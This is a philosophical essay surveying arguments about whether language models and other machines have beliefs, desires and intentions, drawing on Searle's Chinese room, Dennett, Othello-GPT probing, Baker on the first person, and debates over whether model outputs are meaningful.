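Lederman and Mahowald have another argument, which applies to intention as well as belief, against a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, that passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

One argument holds that a language model's words can get their meaning from the human writing they come from. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because the copy traces back to a word that an author wrote. Even a new sentence can get its meaning in this way, because the model combines words in ways that depend on how people combine them intelligibly.

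This doesn't explain how a model could introduce a new name. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for the person, and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him in the model's training text. On a standard theory, a speaker who introduces a name must intend to use it to refer to someone. So if the new name refers, and the theory applies to machines, the model had an intention.

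Perhaps the intention belonged to a person. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- The model's makers may have intended its words to refer. But someone could have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if its words then meant nothing.
- The user may have intended the new name to refer to whomever the text described. But a program could send the model random prompts and happen to produce this one, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
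- A reader may supply the meaning. But if a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from it, and the frog would still not have said anything.

They also deny that the intention comes from the people whose feedback shapes a model in training, since models trained without such feedback seem able to do the task too. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the view that the intention behind a model's design can give its output meaning and truth-value.

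The Robespierre example is less clear than it looks, because his ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety, which the model mentioned, and was executed in the same week. If the model had not settled on either man before it began to write, perhaps the name referred to nobody until the description narrowed it down. Lederman and Mahowald's second example avoids this problem. A model draws a picture with typed characters, names the parts, and uses those names to describe the picture. The parts did not exist until the model produced them, and it is easy to check which part each name goes with.

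Even so, one can accept that the names refer and give up the theory, which philosophers devised with people in mind, that naming always requires an intention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about a different theory, on which words are about things because their function is to correspond to those things. If that theory is true of language models, their words are about the world, but it doesn't follow that the models produce this correspondence intentionally. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the new names provide some evidence of attitudes, and they have some sympathy with denying that the names refer at all.

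### The whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, the strongest conclusion discussed here. They start from simple observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They then appeal to holism, the idea that such capacities come in a connected network. On this view, anything that understands and answers questions must also have such things as beliefs and goals. They deny that their argument depends on functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays.

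Much of Cappelen and Dever's case consists of replies to bad arguments against it. They answer the common claim that a language model is just autocomplete by pointing out that being a basketball player doesn't make Michael Jordan just a basketball player. They answer the argument from a model's bizarre mistakes by pointing out that children give irrelevant answers and blame imaginary friends, yet nobody doubts that children have minds.

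These replies seem right, but they only remove reasons for doubt. The positive argument depends on observations described in terms a sceptic won't accept. Someone who doubts that the program greeted the visitor or answered the question will say only that "Good morning" and "Paris" appeared on a screen. If answering a question requires an intention to answer it, anyone who reports that ChatGPT answered has already assumed that it intended something. Cappelen and Dever spend a chapter defending their starting point, and they can fairly add that a sceptic who insists on describing only the text has also assumed something. But then neither side's description is neutral evidence.

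### Where Balzac was married

Frankish adopts Dennett's approach because he wants to give language models the benefit of the doubt. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and which town Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should visit to see where he married. The replies all fitted the first answer. From the design stance we could predict that the program would say something appropriate, but Frankish thinks we could predict what it would say only by ascribing to it the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. On another trial it said Paris, so the belief was not very stable.

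Beliefs alone don't lead anyone to speak, however. People usually say things because they want to inform, warn or persuade someone. Frankish thinks it would be wrong to ascribe such desires to a language model, even on Dennett's approach, which tells us to ascribe the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs. People need to communicate because they have to cooperate to survive. A language model has no needs, so it would gain nothing by informing anyone about Balzac. But if we deny that it has any such desire, we seem unable to explain why it says anything, and the predictions depended on treating it as saying things for reasons.

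He avoids the problem by ascribing a single desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On his account, ChatGPT says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believes this and believes that saying so is a good move. He concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and almost no desires.

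Wanting to play the chat game may not differ from wanting to communicate. Suppose a user misreads an answer and writes that Balzac must have been married in Russia. Someone who wanted to inform her would correct her, and so would someone who wanted to make informative and truthful moves in the game. Frankish says that two ways of interpreting a model's beliefs may be just notational variants if they predict the same responses. By that standard, the two descriptions of its desires may be too. He prefers the chat-game description because it ascribes less and because a language model has no needs. But the second reason concerns what kind of thing the model is, not how well a desire predicts what it does.

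Frankish also has to explain why people aren't merely playing the chat game. He answers that what people say is connected with much else they do, and that we must ascribe a wider range of desires to them to predict it all. A chatbot in 2023 did little except produce text. An AI agent that writes that it will fix a program, then edits the code and runs the tests, has more of the connection between words and actions that Frankish found only in people. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents that keep their goals in readable text and make and update plans to achieve them. They say such agents function as though they have desires and beliefs.

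### Whether belief can come without intention

If we infer beliefs from behaviour, we have to infer desires from it at the same time. A chess computer's move could mean that it wants to win and believes your queen is in danger, or that it wants to lose and believes your queen is safe. Dennett accepted that ascriptions of belief and desire must be interdependent. For living things, we can narrow down these ascriptions using the creature's needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

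On Dennett's version, then, a system can't have beliefs without desires. A program that only kept a log of doors would have no beliefs, because a belief about doors wouldn't help to explain anything it did. McCarthy thought that adding goals strengthens the criteria for belief, but he also wanted to count changes in a machine's internal state as changes of belief where this was reasonable. On his less demanding criteria, the program could perhaps believe that a door is open without wanting anything.

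Neither version, though, includes intention. Goldstein and Lederman's definition mentions only beliefs and desires. A chess program might calculate each move afresh and store nothing between moves. Its opponent can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win and has certain beliefs about the board. Supposing that it settled on an attack three moves ago would not improve her predictions. If she changed the position between moves, it would play from the new position, and nothing in its play would show that it had abandoned a plan. By the interpretationist's standard, it has beliefs and a desire but no intention that lasts from one move to the next.

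Even if a program believes the door is open and wants it shut, an interpretationist therefore needs further evidence before ascribing to it an intention to shut the door. Suppose the program sends a command to the motor and the motor jams. If it then tries the backup motor, and after that asks a technician to close the door by hand, we can better predict its behaviour by supposing that it is settled on closing the door than by supposing only that it wants the door closed.

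## The case against machine attitudes: from meaning and from the first person

A program that tries a backup motor when the first one jams behaves as if it were settled on closing the door. Searle would have denied that it is, because he thought nothing in a program is about a door unless people use it to stand for one. If he was right, the program neither believes anything about the door nor intends to close it. Lynne Rudder Baker, an American philosopher, also denied that a computer could intend to close a door, but her reason was that it can't think of itself as "I". She was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that computers have thoughts about other things. People who doubt that machines have minds often use both arguments together, but someone who accepts only Baker's can still say that the program believes the door is open.

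### Borrowed meaning

The word "door" on an architect's plan is about a door only because people read it that way, so philosophers say it has derived intentionality. A person's belief that the door is open seems different, since it doesn't need a reader. Searle called this intrinsic intentionality. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Searle, John (1932–)* (1998), he thought that language gets its meaning from the intrinsic intentionality of the mind, which he took to be a biological feature of the brain.

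Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, illustrates the difference with two cases in which something goes wrong. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because only the people who read it take the number to be about the temperature.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, grouped computers with the thermometer. In his view, any intentionality a computer seems to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. He counted beliefs, desires and intentions as states with intentionality, so a machine with no intentionality of its own would have none of them. He thought people say an automatic door "knows when to open" because their tools are extensions of their own purposes.

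Searle also had a short answer to McCarthy, who had ascribed beliefs to thermostats. He said the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He openly asserted this without arguing for it, and his argument was about programs in general. He did ask readers to think hard about what it would take for the metal on the wall to have beliefs that could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. McCarthy could reply that a very simple belief needn't have such variety.

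### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote a program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give this answer too, because it had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some people concluded that it literally understood the story.

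Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to pass out when other symbols come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the symbols they give him a story involving a hamburger and questions about it, and they call the symbols he gives back answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese.

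The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shapes.
2. A person could follow any such rules, and so give the right answers, without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So running the right program is not enough for understanding, or for any other state with intrinsic intentionality.

The third step relies on Searle's claim, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". The words "qua computer" matter because Searle denied only that anything could think solely because it ran a certain program. He thought that machines can think, because brains are machines. He also thought that an artificial device with the same causal powers as a brain could think, and that Martians made of different stuff might. Later he went further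 and held that a computer has symbols only if someone interprets it as having them. As Endicott points out, that differs significantly from the Chinese room argument, which assumes that the computer has symbols and concerns whether they are enough for meaning.

Searle argued that connecting the program to the world through a camera and motors would not supply the missing meaning or give the program intentions. He supposed that some of the symbols he receives come from a robot's camera and that some of those he sends out move its arms. He would still only be matching shapes, without seeing what is in front of the camera or intending to move the arms.

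Many people reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this answer assumes that if he doesn't understand, nothing in him does. If someone asks him in English whether the customer ate the hamburger, he doesn't know what they mean, but if they ask in Chinese, he writes the right answer. An interpretationist could say that one body contains two sets of beliefs, only one of which includes anything about the hamburger.

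Searle found this absurd. He thought the only reason to believe it was that the Chinese answers were right, and he had already said that right answers were not enough. But an interpretationist thinks that sufficiently good answers, together with whatever else the system does, can be enough. The example shows that, on this view, a man could carry around a believer he knew nothing about, which is hard to accept but doesn't prove the view false.

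### Sampling and choosing

Keshet applies Searle's distinction to large language models, in an argument about moral responsibility:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does is morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
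5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

The fourth step is supported partly by the way these models produce text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software can then take the most probable token or draw one at random from the more likely ones. The random draw can produce different answers to the same prompt, which may look like choice. Keshet objects that an action is free because it is the agent's own, not because it is unpredictable, and that randomness doesn't make an action anyone's own.

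This seems right, but it has little bearing on whether models choose, because the question remains open even if the software always takes the most probable token and nothing is random. Suppose a woman narrows a list of twenty restaurants to two and tosses a coin. She made a choice when she narrowed the list, although the toss itself wasn't one. Similarly, if a language model chooses anything, it must do so when it computes the probabilities.

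Keshet thinks it doesn't, because training rewards the model for predicting the next token in human writing, not for grasping what the writing means. He adds that sampling plays no part in training. This describes the first stage of training, but developers usually then have people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and adjust the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the general strategy of arguing from a model's causal history that it lacks a mind, and conclude that the strategy isn't decisive. They think people may provisionally ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, but should be more careful about ascribing consciousness.

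Keshet also notes that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Mistakes alone wouldn't show that the model has no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people readily answer a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built it. But Keshet's complaint is that the model doesn't stand by what it has written, which bears more on commitment than on belief.

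His second step therefore combines two requirements, and a system could meet one without meeting the other. If nothing in a language model is intrinsically about anything, it has neither beliefs nor intentions. If the model lacks only the ability to regard its actions as its own, it might still believe that promises are binding, but it could not commit itself to keeping one.

### A drinks machine in Panama

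Dennett accepted that machines get their aboutness from elsewhere but denied that people are any different. He imagined a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When a coin of the right size and weight drops in, the machine goes into a certain state and releases a drink. A matching metal slug puts it into that state by mistake. The owner then ships the machine to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, works just as well. If people there install it because it accepts quarter-balboas, an American quarter puts it into that state by mistake. The state is now about a different coin, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

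Most people will agree that what the drinks machine's states are about depends on what those states are for, but insist that their own thoughts are different. Dennett replied that natural selection designed people, as engineers designed the machine. In his view, what a person's states are about also depends on what those states are for, and nothing further inside the person determines it.

The paper *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) identifies four claims that Dennett seems to want to establish: that people lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. It argues that he establishes none of them for thoughts. The claims also fit together badly, because it is hard to see how people could have only derived intentionality if there is no distinction between it and original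 intentionality.

Evolution also differs from an engineer in that it has no thoughts about anything. The machine can derive its meaning from the engineer's thoughts about quarters, but people have no such source in natural selection. If natural selection gave our states their aboutness, it did so without having any itself.

This answers Dennett's claim that human thoughts have only borrowed meaning, but it also raises a problem for Searle. If a process that understands nothing can produce states that are about things, we need a reason to think that training a neural network could not. Searle's reason was that intentionality depends on the causal powers of brains, just as lactation depends on the chemistry of glands. But he didn't specify these powers, and he called it an empirical question whether something made of different materials could have them.

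### Looking for a board

Goldstein and Levinstein think language models meet certain conditions for representation, which come mostly from theories that explain representation by physical processes. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists didn't describe the rules or the board, but the model learned to produce mostly legal moves.

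According to informational theories, a state can represent something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Li and colleagues trained a separate program, called a probe, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

The probe's success alone doesn't show that the model uses information about the state of the board. The model's activity might preserve only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned to work out the board from that. Causal theories therefore require that a representation affect what the system does. The researchers altered the activity that the probe had read as the state of the board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

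Structural theories require that the relations between representations mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, a few examples that matched the names of reddish colours to numerical colour values. The model could then predict values for blues. This suggests that it had already learned how colours relate to one another, and needed only to connect those relations to the numbers.

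Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by what it was selected for. A toad has a state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and toads with that state caught more flies, so natural selection kept it. Training also keeps whatever reduces a model's errors. Training adjusts the model in a particular direction instead of relying on random mutations, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, since either kind of selection lets us say what a state is for.

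The evidence is more mixed on a fifth condition, that representations should work together as they do in ordinary reasoning. Some research suggests that Othello-GPT relies partly on a large collection of narrow rules. Language models have also learned that A is B without being able to produce the statement that B is A.

A model that has only read about cats may still seem too far removed from cats to represent them. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about them, and that this writing causes states in the model. A representation also needn't be caused by what it represents. A barometer can indicate a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Some models now take in images as well as text.

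The Othello research challenges Searle's claim that the meaning of a computer's states exists only in the minds of its makers and users. Nobody built a representation of the board into the model. The researchers had to look for one and might not have found it. Searle could reply that tree rings also carry information that people have to discover, yet a tree has no thoughts about its age. But a tree doesn't use the information in its rings to control its growth, whereas the model's representation of the board affects which moves it produces.

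Searle would still say that the board means nothing to the model. If using the information to choose moves isn't enough for the board to mean something to the model, we can fairly ask what else is required. Consciousness is one possible answer, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, by 2010 Searle was describing his conclusion in terms of consciousness as well as intentionality. But an interpretationist doesn't accept this further requirement, and the Chinese room provides little independent support for it.

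Even if Goldstein and Levinstein are right about representation, it doesn't follow that language models have beliefs or intentions. They think a model must also have robust dispositions to act, and they consider it an open question whether language models do. AI agents that write software break a task into steps, follow a plan and revise it when something fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and intentions. But users set the agents' goals, most sessions begin without memory of earlier ones, and small changes to a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

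Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is perhaps the most serious threat. They suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied outputs. It seems less important that users set the goals, since a builder who gets her plans from a client still intends to build the house.

### "I shall do A"

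Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, doesn't deny that a computer's states have content. Her argument, slightly reworded, is this:

1. Anything that is an agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Anything that can form intentions must have a first-person perspective that can't be reduced to anything else.
3. Machines have no such perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

She treats the first premise as a definition. For the second, she adopts the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's account, on which to intend to do A is to be disposed to think "I shall do A" and endorse it. A person can intend to get to a lecture on time, for example, without putting the thought into words, even to herself. But the thought must connect the action to the thinker as "I". Jones doesn't intend to go home if he merely connects going home with a man who happens to be Jones.

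Some reports of intention don't seem to involve such a thought. In "Jake intends for Dan to go home," the only action described is Dan's. Baker suggests that Jake must intend to do something himself to get Dan to go home, such as telling him to go. She adds that intentions require first-person beliefs. When Woodrow Wilson intended to make the world safe for democracy, he had to believe that he could influence other nations, and he could not have believed that his future was fixed regardless of what he intended.

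To show that thinking of oneself as "I" is special, Baker tells a story about J. Johnson, a New York millionaire. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him in Vermont, where he forgets who he is and finds work on a sheep farm. He reads about the missing J. Johnson in the newspaper, and so believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. Since he can hold either belief without the other, "I am wealthy" doesn't mean the same to him as "J. Johnson is wealthy", although both are about him.

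### Oedipus and the computer

Baker argues for the third premise by asking whether anyone could program a first-person perspective. A program transforms the information it receives according to rules. But she says no rule takes a person from facts about someone who is in fact himself to the belief that he is that person. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. Without any first-person beliefs to start with, he could never have reached that conclusion.

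Baker argues that better hardware wouldn't provide what programming can't. We will always be able to describe a computer's states without the first person, she says, because "I" works differently for computers. If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be having a heart attack instead, but she can't be wrong about whose chest it is. Baker then imagines a computer called Q that answers questions about itself and another computer, R. Q answers correctly when a question requires names, but whenever it has to use "I", it answers as if it were R. She concludes that a computer's "I" is just another name, which the computer can apply to the wrong thing. In her view, a computer that scans itself only scans something that happens to be itself, just as a self-defrosting refrigerator only defrosts a refrigerator that happens to be itself.

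The Oedipus example is not enough to support Baker's conclusion. If nobody can reason from names and descriptions alone to a first belief about himself, then people must get their first-person beliefs some other way, and her argument doesn't rule out building a machine that has such beliefs from the start.

Q's mistakes with "I" are also poor evidence that it lacks a first-person perspective. Some young children swap "I" and "you", and we conclude that they haven't mastered the words, not that they can't tell their own pain from someone else's. Q's fault may likewise be only in the part that chooses words. Baker herself says that a machine's use of "I" doesn't prove that it has a first-person perspective, just as its use of "pain" doesn't prove that it has feelings. If so, misusing "I" doesn't seem to prove that it lacks that perspective.

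Baker's claim about self-scanning fails even for a simple invented machine. Suppose a hospital has several delivery robots, and one of them, robot 7, doesn't have its own number in its memory. It receives a message that robot 7's battery is flat. It records this and reports that someone should help robot 7, but carries on with its round. When its own battery gauge reads low, it goes straight to the charger. To describe what happened, we have to say that the robot had recorded that robot 7's battery was flat but not that its own was. Baker used J. Johnson to draw the same distinction.

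She could answer that the robot still has no first-person perspective, and most people would agree. But then the failure of substituting a name for "himself" doesn't show that J. Johnson has such a perspective. The clinic's database posed the same problem for substitution in general, since it had two records for one man even though it had no mind.

### Berkich's reply

*Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018) begins by strengthening Baker's argument. Baker claims in her title that computers can't act, so she needs to show that machines couldn't have a first-person perspective, not just that they lack one now. Her reason must be that a machine can only transform separate pieces of input by fixed rules, and that nothing that does only this could be self-conscious.

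Berkich thinks this treats every machine like an old wind-up toy car whose route a child set by fitting a notched plastic disc. Other machines gather information that nobody gave them in advance, learn by trial and error, or run programs that developed through mutation and selection. This is a good reply to the claim that machines know only what programmers tell them, but it doesn't address Baker's main point, that no amount of information about a thing that happens to be oneself leads to a thought about oneself. Berkich grants that nobody knows how to program the kind of first-person perspective she describes. His more important reply is that intentions don't require one.

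For this he uses Davidson's causal account of acting with an intention. On this account, someone does A with the intention of doing B if and only if:

1. she has a favourable attitude to doing B;
2. she believes that by doing A she will do B;
3. this attitude and this belief cause her to do A in the right way.

The words "in the right way" rule out lucky accidents. Smith boards a plane marked "London" because he wants to go to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's attitudes led him to board, and he got where he wanted to go, but only by luck. Nobody has been able to say in general what the right way is.

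Davidson's account handles Strategic Bomber better than McCarthy's did. The bomber believes that dropping his bombs will kill the children, but he has no favourable attitude to killing them, so he doesn't drop the bombs with the intention of killing them. However, the account covers only actions already under way, so it doesn't explain what it is to intend today to open a door tomorrow.

The account doesn't mention the thought "I shall do A". Baker could still object that the second condition requires a first-person belief, if it means that the agent must believe "By doing A, I will do B". Berkich answers that we can read the condition *de re*, as a belief about a particular thing, however the believer thinks of it. The agent then needs only to believe, of something that is in fact itself, that it will do B by doing A. That requires the agent to represent itself, but not to be self-conscious.

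This reading seems too weak. Suppose J. Johnson, on his sheep farm, reads that a J. Johnson can recover his fortune by signing a form at a New York bank, and he would be glad to see the man do it. He believes, of the man who is in fact himself, that signing the form will recover that man's fortune. But he stays on the farm because he doesn't know that he is the man. A *de re* belief about oneself therefore doesn't explain why anyone acts.

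Berkich's better suggestion is that a person often does something simply because he believes it will bring about something else. His example is Thog, a caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog had to stop and endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger", the tiger would probably eat him. Baker could fairly reply that she required only a disposition to think this, so Thog needn't stop to think it. But the example also suggests that Thog doesn't need to represent himself at all. He needs to believe that climbing the tree is a way to escape. Since his beliefs move only his own limbs, he doesn't have to work out who should climb.

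Berkich applies this to the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but they mapped the ground and chose routes around slopes and obstacles. He thinks they come closer to Davidson's account than to Castañeda's, though he calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort". He also admits that his argument needs a further one to show that machines can have attitudes such as beliefs. Davidson denied that even animals without language have beliefs, and he would have said the same of the rovers. Searle would have denied that anything in the rovers was about Mars. So even if Berkich's reply to Baker succeeds, he must also answer Searle to show that any machine has an intention.

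### The dog and the bone

Baker's view of animals changed the argument. In 1981, she accepted that dogs do things intentionally in a sense, but denied that they are full agents, because they can't entertain propositions. In later work, which Berkich describes, she distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. Infants and many animals have only the rudimentary kind, which is enough for a minimal, unreflective form of agency. People develop the robust kind, which involves being able to think of oneself as oneself.

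Baker's example is a dog that buries a bone and later digs it up. Its reasoning runs roughly: want bone, bone is over there, so dig over there. The word "I" doesn't appear. The dog needs no concept of itself because it is automatically at the centre of its own world. Much the same explanation works for Thog.

If that is right, the second premise of the 1981 argument is too strong for minimal agents. A dog can dig to get a bone without being able to think "I shall get the bone". Berkich suggests that extending the distinction to artefacts might allow machines at least minimal agency, and he notes Baker's later argument that artefacts are not inherently inferior to natural objects. But she seems to have assumed that there is something it is like to be a dog, and she could deny even the rudimentary perspective to a machine that experiences nothing. Berkich also complains that she never explains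 how children get from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one. They all do, so the gap can be crossed, although the earlier argument made that seem impossible.

### What Baker's argument leaves to belief

If Baker's original argument is sound, a program can't have intentions or certain beliefs, such as "I am going to open the door" or "My battery is low". According to cognitivism, intending to open the door involves believing that one will open it, so the program's inability to have that belief would be a second reason to deny it intentions.

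Baker's argument gives no reason to deny that a program believes the door is open. Some thoughts don't involve the first person, and her examples are the thought that two and two make four and the thought that Smith believes that two and two make four. She grants for the sake of argument, without claiming it is true, that computers can have such thoughts in the weak sense of having internal states with propositional content. But a state can have content without being a belief, so someone who wants to show that a program believes the door is open still has to say what makes its state a belief, and has to answer Searle.

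Baker says that nobody can have a concept of things as different from oneself without being able to think of oneself as "I", and infers that a computer has no genuine perspective. Davidson held that a believer must grasp the difference between what it takes to be so and what is so. Someone who accepted both claims could go further and argue that a computer can't contrast itself with the world, and so can't believe anything about it. But this argument depends on Davidson's first step, that having beliefs requires having the concept of a belief, and the example of the dog that finds its bowl empty gives us reason to doubt that.

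Belief might also depend on intention if beliefs have to guide action, as Bennett thought, and only something with intentions can act. But acting in this sense needn't involve a thought about oneself. A chess program that calculates each move afresh can look for White's best move on White's turn without representing that it is White or that it will be the one to move. If an interpretationist is right that such a program believes Black's queen is in danger, Baker's argument gives us no reason to deny it.

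## Whether a machine without intentions can assert, mean or lie

Baker's argument leaves open whether a program believes the door is open, but people usually try to judge this by what the program "says". Her 1981 article ends with a list, which Berkich quotes, of things computers can't do if they can't form intentions. They can't lie, because lying involves an intent to deceive. They can't try to avoid mistakes, because that means intending to conform to some rule, and they can't be malevolent, because they have no wicked intentions. Most significantly, she thought, they can't make assertions, ask questions or make promises, because these are intentional actions.

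Her point about assertion also affects how we attribute beliefs. When someone asserts that the door is open, we normally take this as evidence that they believe it. If a program displays the same sentence and nobody has asserted anything, we need another reason to connect the sentence with a belief.

Even if machines have no intentions, Baker's conclusion about these verbs follows only if each verb requires an intention. "Promise" and "lie" do, since nobody promises or lies by accident, but it is less clear that "say" does.

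### The grammar of "says"

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that grammar may strengthen people's habit of treating programs as speakers, but does not claim that grammar causes it. In linguistic theory, a verb gives roles to the nouns that go with it. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", "says" gives ChatGPT the role of an agent, so readers may take it for someone who means to tell them about Paris.

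A grammatical agent need not intend anything, as "The wind opened the door" shows. People can also say that a stopped clock says ten past four and add, without contradiction, that nobody meant it to say that. So "say" has one sense close to "display", which requires no intention, and another close to "assert". Someone equivocates if they accept "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital" in the first sense and then conclude something that requires the second, for example that ChatGPT is vouching for the claim.

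The review recommends replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". This is safer, but we often need to know which answer the output gives, and an output can contain an answer that is rejected in the next sentence. To find out, we have to read the output as sentences with meanings, and some philosophers deny that we are entitled to do even that.

### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

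Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. For words to have a literal meaning on a particular occasion, whoever produces them must have certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Large language models can't plausibly have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of large language models are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with a story about Sita, who sees a bat, the kind used in sports, stuck in a window. She mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally think she is talking about the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge what Sita said false. If so, her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant, although her listeners had every reason to interpret it differently.

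They argue that intentions matter even when a word seems unambiguous, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something must settle which conventions a speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. Still, speakers can't choose any meaning they like. Sita can't say this to Canadians in Toronto and mean the back of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand.

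Since small children talk without thinking about conventions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes. For Sita to implicitly intend to communicate a thought is just for that thought to explain what she says. If her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she intends to talk about the animal. Someone who intends to open a door is settled on a course of action, and Sita's implicit intention requires much less than that.

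They give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even this:

- Software splits text into tokens according to how often strings of characters occur, so a token may not be a meaningful word.
- The model receives the same vector, or list of numbers, for "bat" whether the text is about animals or cricket.
- Training rewards the prediction of tokens. If a model has implicit intentions at all, they are intentions to predict tokens.
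- If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which subway line goes there and wants to answer. A model has no memories of Jackson Heights, only of which tokens tend to occur together.

The point about "bat" is true only of the model's initial input. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that the model then computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it. Training pushes the vectors for "racket" in one direction when "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when "din" and "banging" are. They cite evidence that models distinguish word senses this way and use the distinction to produce text. Othello-GPT's representation of the board affected its moves, which also makes it doubtful that models store only facts about tokens. This doesn't prove that a model means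 anything by "bat", but if an implicit intention is only a suitable internal state that explains the output, it is harder to be sure that models have none.

### Borrowing words from other speakers

Another reply is that a model can use words with the meanings they have among the people whose writing it learned from. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen defend this reply, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt one of their examples. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she tells her teacher so. Kurt Gödel proved it, so she is wrong, but she has still said something about Peano. The name refers to him when she uses it because she got it from people who use it for him. A language model also gets the name from such people.

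Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that Lucy refers to Peano but argue that she does so with an intention. They appeal to the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor when she uses it. Lucy meets Kripke's condition without thinking about it, because the concept she acquired from the website explains her later use of the name.

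Mandelkern and Linzen allow that speakers may need a very light intention, such as a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and see no clear argument that language models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention wouldn't settle which kind of bat a speaker means by "bat", and that models lack implicit intentions of either sort.

The aardvark example supports them less than they suggest. The aardvark's owner broke the connection with earlier speakers by deciding to use a name in a new way. It doesn't follow that someone who makes no such decision needs a further intention to keep the connection.

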